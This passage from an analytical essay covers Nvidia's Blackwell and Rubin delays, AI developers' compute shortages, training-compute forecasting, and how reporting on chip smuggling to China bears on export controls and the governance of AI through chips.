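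That policy later caused trouble inside Nvidia. A proposed $250 billion plan to support an OpenAI data center in Ohio had shrunk to $120 billion by November 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress Named Interim CEO After Challenging Huang* (2026). Huang unexpectedly resigned that month and Kress became interim chief executive, according to Hinchliffe's *Why Nvidia turned to 'strategic' CFO Colette Kress* (2026).

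OpenAI was meanwhile reducing its dependence on Nvidia. In October 2025 it agreed to install six gigawatts of AMD's chips over several years, starting in the second half of 2026, and a week later it announced its deal with Broadcom. Startups had far less bargaining power, and some turned to investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, which had thousands of Nvidia chips to rent out.

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, grew faster than its contracts for computing power. On 7 April 2026 Palazzolo reported in The Information, under the headline "Anthropic's Compute Crunch Strikes Again", that the company's annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, up 58%, or about $11 billion, since the end of February. OpenAI's annualized revenue had been $25 billion in February, so Anthropic may already have been the larger business. Yet Anthropic was the one short of computing power. OpenAI had committed to spending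 $600 billion over five years and was expected to burn more than $200 billion before it generated any cash. Servers ordered in response to a surge in revenue arrive many months later, so a developer's share of the supply depends heavily on how much money it was willing to risk a year or two earlier.

Anthropic has since looked for more chips in several places. The Information reported that Anthropic was in talks with Samsung about manufacturing its own chip. Nvidia said in a November 2026 press release that it had expanded Anthropic's access to Blackwell and Rubin through cloud companies (TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, 2026). OpenAI is further along with its own chip, Jalapeño. The Information most recently reported that OpenAI may install the chips in a data center owned by SB Energy.

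Around the end of November 2026, The Information's coverage shifted to excess supply. *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply" in the preceding weeks. A few days later, *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* raised the possibility that some developers had committed to too many servers. Brokers said that AI startups were quietly trying to pass rented servers on to others.

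Brokers are well placed to notice a glut because they see both the servers on offer and the prices. But they see much less of the long contracts that the biggest developers sign directly with cloud companies. A startup's few hundred spare GPUs are also of little use to a developer that needs 100,000 in one place. Small lots may well be in surplus while large clusters are scarce, and a few weeks of falling rental prices aren't enough to tell whether the shortage of large clusters is ending.

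### Rubin and the disputed Kyber rack

Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, pairs Rubin GPUs with a new Nvidia processor called Vera. The first version keeps Oberon, the rack design that gave customers so much trouble with Blackwell. In the months before shipments began, Phoebe Liu wrote in The Information that executives at several cloud companies had run early tests and expected the new racks to be much easier to install. The executives had been through the difficulties of 2025 and had no obvious reason to flatter Nvidia, but a test on a few racks could easily miss the faults that appear when thousands run together.

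Nvidia had intended to put four processor dies in each package of Rubin Ultra, the version of Rubin planned for 2027. At the end of June 2026, news emerged from SemiAnalysis that Nvidia had gone back to two, which would halve the planned computing power of each package. In *Probleme beim Packaging*, Schilling attributes the change to packaging problems, the same part of the process that SemiAnalysis had blamed for Blackwell's delay.

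On 5 July SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber, the new rack for Rubin Ultra, would slip by more than a year to 2028. Kyber would hold 144 GPU packages, twice as many as an Oberon rack. Connecting them would take more than 20,000 cables, so Nvidia designed a single rigid circuit board to replace the cables. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) cites trade analyses that describe a board of nearly a square meter, with 78 layers of wiring and lines 25 micrometers apart or less. Signals weaken and distort more easily with more layers, and one bad layer can ruin the whole board.

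SemiAnalysis added that Nvidia had dropped a stopgap, two Oberon racks bolted back to back, because its largest customers did not want to run two cabinets as a single machine. If that is right, the largest group of Rubin Ultra GPUs that can work as one machine in 2027 will be no bigger than Oberon already allows. Developers could still build larger clusters by linking racks over slower networks.

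Nvidia's full reply to Tom's Hardware was "Our roadmap is intact," which the publication noted could mean the original roadmap or one that Nvidia had already revised. On 15 July Huang told reporters in Tokyo that reports of manufacturing delays were "not true", according to Hsiao (2026) in *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay*. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, noted that Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin but did not address the reported Kyber delay. Nvidia had responded similarly to the August 2024 report, making a true statement that did not quite address what was reported.

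Suppliers in Taiwan thought a Kyber delay would have little effect on Nvidia's plans or its dominance, according to Tu (2026), in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* says SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia's data center computing revenue to come in 20% above Wall Street's forecasts for the second half of Nvidia's financial year. This makes SemiAnalysis's report on Kyber more credible, since the firm was evidently not looking for reasons to mark Nvidia down. Nobody outside Nvidia and its suppliers will be able to check that report before 2027.

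The first version of Rubin, which SemiAnalysis had not said was late, arrived on time. Nvidia had promised production shipments from the fall of 2026. In August it forecast $20 billion of Vera Rubin sales for the quarter ending on 25 October, about a fifth of its data center revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported that it met the forecast. Blackwell had made $11.0 billion in its first big quarter, but Nvidia was much smaller then, so this was nearly a third of its data center revenue, compared with 19% for Vera Rubin.

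Nvidia's November press release lists CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius among the companies running the new racks. AWS, one of the eight cloud companies due to receive early shipments, is not on the list, though the list may be incomplete. The release also gives no number of racks, so the $20 billion measures Nvidia's sales, and most of the machines sold may not yet be in use by developers.

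## What the reports can tell forecasters and regulators

A developer whose chips arrive late loses the training it would have done on them. The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, which is a simple product:

training FLOP = number of GPUs × peak speed of each GPU × share of peak achieved × seconds of training

Suppose Microsoft was preparing 60,000 Blackwells for OpenAI, the middle of The Information's range. If each had a peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second and OpenAI achieved 35% of that speed, OpenAI would lose about 4 × 10^26 FLOP from a 90-day delay (7.8 million seconds).

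Nvidia advertises a peak speed of 10 × 10^15 FLOP per second for a GB200 module with two GPUs, or 5 × 10^15 per GPU. This figure assumes that the chip can skip half the multiplications because half the numbers are zero, which is rarely true in training. Without that assumption, the peak speed is 2.5 × 10^15 per GPU, which SemiAnalysis also lists. The same correction reduces the H100's advertised speed to about 0.99 × 10^15, so OpenAI would have needed about 150,000 H100s to match the peak speed of its 60,000 Blackwells.

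The 35% is the least certain input. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15% to 35% for most of the training that two Chinese developers did on a version of the H100 with slower connections. The trouble with early Blackwell racks makes a low share plausible, and at 15%, OpenAI's loss falls below 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If The Information's figure counted two-GPU modules instead of single GPUs, the loss at 35% doubles to 8 × 10^26 FLOP.

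Even the low estimate is a lot of computing. As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, was for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers seldom publish these numbers, so there may have been larger runs.

### From one cluster to a forecast

The computing power used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If every frontier run slips by three months, the computing power forecast for any given date falls by a factor of 5^0.25, or about 1.5. A one-month slip, which Culpan's sources reported for the first racks, lowers it by a factor of only 1.14.

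The factor of 1.5 from a three-month delay matters less the further ahead one forecasts. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate runs from fourfold to sixfold a year, so the high forecast is 1.5 times the low one after one year and more than three times after three years. News of such a delay therefore helps in forecasting the next few months but is of little use in forecasting 2030.

The factor of 1.5 is also an upper limit, because it holds only if every developer has to wait for the late chip. OpenAI could ask Microsoft for Hoppers instead, but replacing the whole cluster in one place would have been hard. Epoch AI lists xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis as the world's largest AI data center in February 2025, with the equivalent of 200,000 H100s, and few other sites can have come close to 150,000. That many H100s would also have drawn up to 105 megawatts, not counting the servers around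 them, which is slightly more than the complete Blackwell racks.

Google trains its main models on its own TPU chips, so a flaw in Blackwell could delay its cloud customers without delaying its own largest runs. By the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom was shipping TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s per quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A developer without its own chips can train for longer on an existing cluster. Running the cluster for 135 days instead of 90 makes up the whole factor of 1.5 in training compute, so the developer releases the same model later.

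A developer can also take chips from other work to supply a final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. For the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. A developer short of chips would probably protect the final run and cut the experiments. That may slow progress as much as cutting the final run would, but it won't appear in any list of large training runs. These shares measure money, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher.

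OpenAI's total computing power shows no obvious effect from the delay. It roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, when it reached the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It might have grown faster without the delay, and the estimate counts all the machines OpenAI had, whether or not they ran reliably. Chips also didn't limit OpenAI's largest training runs that year. GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less computing to train than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI notes that data centers kept growing while training runs did not.

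The slow growth of chip supply is a bigger problem for the fivefold trend than any one delay. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training runs can outgrow the chip supply for a while if developers use more of their chips for each run or train for longer. But Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, a limit that frontier runs were on course to reach around 2027.

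### Press reports and supply data

Epoch AI also publishes the most detailed free estimates of chip supply. Its *AI Chip Components* covers the advanced wafers, packaging and memory that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI infers the number of chips sold, mostly from revenue and estimated prices, and multiplies it by the parts each chip needs. It dates the result eight to ten weeks earlier, because factories use the parts before the chips are sold, then compares the total with world supply.

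Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four companies used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its most advanced processor dies. Forecasters should therefore revise their estimates of total chip output more after a report that TSMC is short of packaging lines than after a report that it is short of wafers. A packaging shortage would also affect Google and Amazon, while a design flaw in Blackwell directly affects only Nvidia's customers.

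These estimates tend to miss short interruptions. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI takes year-end figures from analysts and the trade press, such as 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. It assumes steady growth in between, so its method can't show TSMC's machines standing idle for a few weeks while Nvidia fixed a chip. The memory figures are more reliable because they draw on what SK Hynix and Micron disclose about their sales. Epoch AI runs the calculation 10,000 times with different inputs to get a range, and trusts its annual totals more than its quarterly ones.

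The Information can report an interruption within weeks, but its sources usually know about only one customer or one production line. Its reports are most useful when totals show a change but not its cause. For example, Epoch AI says that recent signs of slower growth in computing power may reflect only a lull between chip generations, and people inside the factories would know whether that is right.

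A forecaster who checks The Information's figures against Epoch AI's may be counting a single leak twice, because Epoch AI takes some of its figures from The Information. Epoch AI based its estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending on reports in The Information and The New York Times, which drew on documents OpenAI had shared with investors. It also took Anthropic's spending from The Information.

### Regulating AI through chips

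Governments can use some of the same facts to regulate AI, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) argues. Developers need data, algorithms and chips, and only the chips are physical objects that a government can withhold. Officials can count the chips, look up their speed, and use the formula for training FLOP to calculate an upper limit on the size of model their owner could have trained. Frontier training runs need many thousands of chips in buildings with huge power supplies, which are hard to hide. Nearly all the chips pass through a few companies, such as Nvidia and TSMC, so rules for those companies affect almost everyone who uses the chips. A government could therefore learn who is training large models, influence who gets chips, and cut off anyone who breaks the rules.

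Sastry and colleagues noted that better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, so a threshold that covers the riskiest models today may miss equally risky ones later. They also warned that close monitoring threatens privacy and could concentrate power in whoever does it. They therefore wanted controls to focus on very large amounts of computing.

The Blackwell delay supports the argument about concentration, since one faulty design held up orders from several of the world's largest companies. The Information's reports on smuggling are a harder test, because they concern chips that the United States was already trying to keep out of China.

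*Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* (Liu, 2024), published ten days after the Blackwell story, described a Chinese appliance company's $120 million order for 300 servers, each with eight H100s. A broker in Malaysia who called himself William said he had set up a shell company for the buyer, with its own website and email addresses. The order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation. William rented space in a data center in Johor Bahru, near Singapore, and had the servers installed and switched on. After the inspectors left, the servers went to China through Hong Kong.

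Another broker, Mike, had 600 such servers in a Hong Kong warehouse when The Information visited in May 2024. The servers held 4,800 H100s worth about $180 million, which he sold for about $230 million. Running at 35% of peak speed for 90 days, those chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within Epoch AI's range for the training compute of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model.

Liu interviewed eight smugglers, Nvidia employees, distributors and US officials, and saw procurement documents. Mike's story is stronger than William's because of the visit to Mike's warehouse. William's story depends mostly on his own word, which is less reliable because he makes his living by deceiving people. Nvidia replied that gray-market resales were "a burden on our business, not a benefit" and that it insisted on compliance from its customers and partners. But Gregory Allen, a policy researcher in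 Washington, thought Nvidia would prefer a smuggled sale to no sale, as long as someone else did the smuggling.

Mike's markup was about 28%, which suggests that US controls were making H100s more expensive in China without making them unobtainable. The inspection William described failed because it checked the servers only once. A count at the time of sale is little help in locating the chips a month later. Three hundred servers in trucks are not easy to find, though large data centers may be.

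Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is discovered. William's and Mike's chips make up less than 3% of the total in the underlying list of cases. Nearly 90% comes from two much larger cases: a US indictment that accuses Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion in servers, and Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. The Information explained how chips were smuggled long before the public had any idea of the scale.

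### DeepSeek's Blackwells

In December 2025 The Information, citing six people with knowledge of the matter, reported that DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI developer, was building its next major model with several thousand smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. The chips had gone to data centers in countries allowed to buy them, where smugglers took the servers apart and sent the pieces to China. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* adds that the data centers were in Southeast Asia, that Nvidia or its partners had installed and tested the servers, and that the smugglers preferred eight-chip servers because they are easier to move than full racks.

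Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of "phantom data centers" built to deceive it, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek Accused of Using Smuggled Nvidia Chips*. It called such smuggling "far-fetched" (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*), but promised to follow up any tips. Nvidia had at least heard of the trick, because William had described almost the same one to The Information sixteen months earlier.

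In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably at its data center in Inner Mongolia (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond.

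The official's statement makes it considerably more likely that DeepSeek had the chips, because the government can draw on intelligence that reporters can't see. It does little to confirm that servers were dismantled. The official was also anonymous, and spoke during an argument in Washington over whether to sell China the H200, a less advanced chip.

People on both sides of the argument over selling chips to China could cite the news that DeepSeek relied on smuggled ones. Chris McGuire, a National Security Council official under President Biden, thought it showed that China would ignore any conditions attached to legal sales. Nvidia's Huang and the White House adviser David Sacks had argued that selling chips to China gives companies such as Huawei less reason to catch up. Saif Khan, another former Biden official, took DeepSeek's reliance on smuggled chips as a sign of how few good ones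 China makes itself. If Khan is right, the export controls are still holding China back even though some chips get through.

A rough calculation fits that view. Five thousand Blackwells running for 90 days at the same 35% utilization perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly a fifteenth of the compute used to train Grok 4. That is enough to train a strong model but far less than the largest American training runs use.

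### The rule on remote access

Liu's 2024 article noted that Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia servers outside China from Google, Microsoft and others instead of smuggling chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

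The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 scores about 15,800 and a Blackwell GPU about 40,000, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s or 300 Blackwells, little more than four NVL72 racks. In 90 days, that many chips could perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, one two-hundredth of the computing OpenAI stood to lose from the Blackwell delay. The rule therefore covers far more than frontier training. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading a customer's chips across several connected buildings. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

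Exporters also need a license to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). William's Malaysian shell company would now need a license. But by August 2024 he was already helping clients set up shell companies in Australia, which is not one of the five countries.

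The rule on data centers applies only when the supplier has "knowledge" of who will use the chips. US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a supplier can't escape the rule just by not asking. But a well-made shell company could still fool a supplier that asks.

### Acting on unnamed sources

To fine a company, a regulator would need invoices, serial numbers or witnesses willing to testify, not just the word of "six people with knowledge of the matter". But it can open an inquiry with much less evidence, and some of The Information's details are specific enough to check. Nvidia should have a record of any inspection of 300 eight-GPU servers in Johor Bahru in the months before August 2024. The Commerce Department could ask for that record and send someone to see whether the servers are still there. The DeepSeek story gives no building, buyer or date, so it would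 be much harder to follow up.

Commerce officials told The Information in 2024 that they were checking end customers and could send companies confidential orders about particular products or buyers. The department can act quickly, without waiting to change its formal rules. In October 2024 Liu reported that it was investigating whether TSMC had made chips for Huawei through intermediaries, and the next month it ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced chips to Chinese clients. In that case the investigation began before the article, so the reporting informed the public more than the regulator.

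Mandatory reporting would give regulators records that they could check against each other. The most useful records would list each large shipment's serial numbers, owner and location, with an update whenever the chips moved. According to Bloomberg's reporting, which Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 may have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI's estimate allows for the possibility that none of the missing GPUs reached China. But mandatory reporting would let regulators find and investigate such gaps without relying on leaks.

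Reports from AI developers would provide different information, such as whether OpenAI's 60,000 units were GPUs or modules and when they started working. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required American companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and clusters capable of 10^20 FLOP per second. OpenAI's planned Blackwell cluster would have exceeded the cluster threshold, and a 90-day training run on it would probably have exceeded the training threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, about when the machines were due.

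Smugglers would lie in their reports, as Mike did on his customs forms, so regulators would still need repeated, unannounced inspections or chips whose location they can verify. Nvidia was developing a location-tracking feature for Blackwell at the end of 2025, according to The Decoder, but it will help only if the chips' owners use it.
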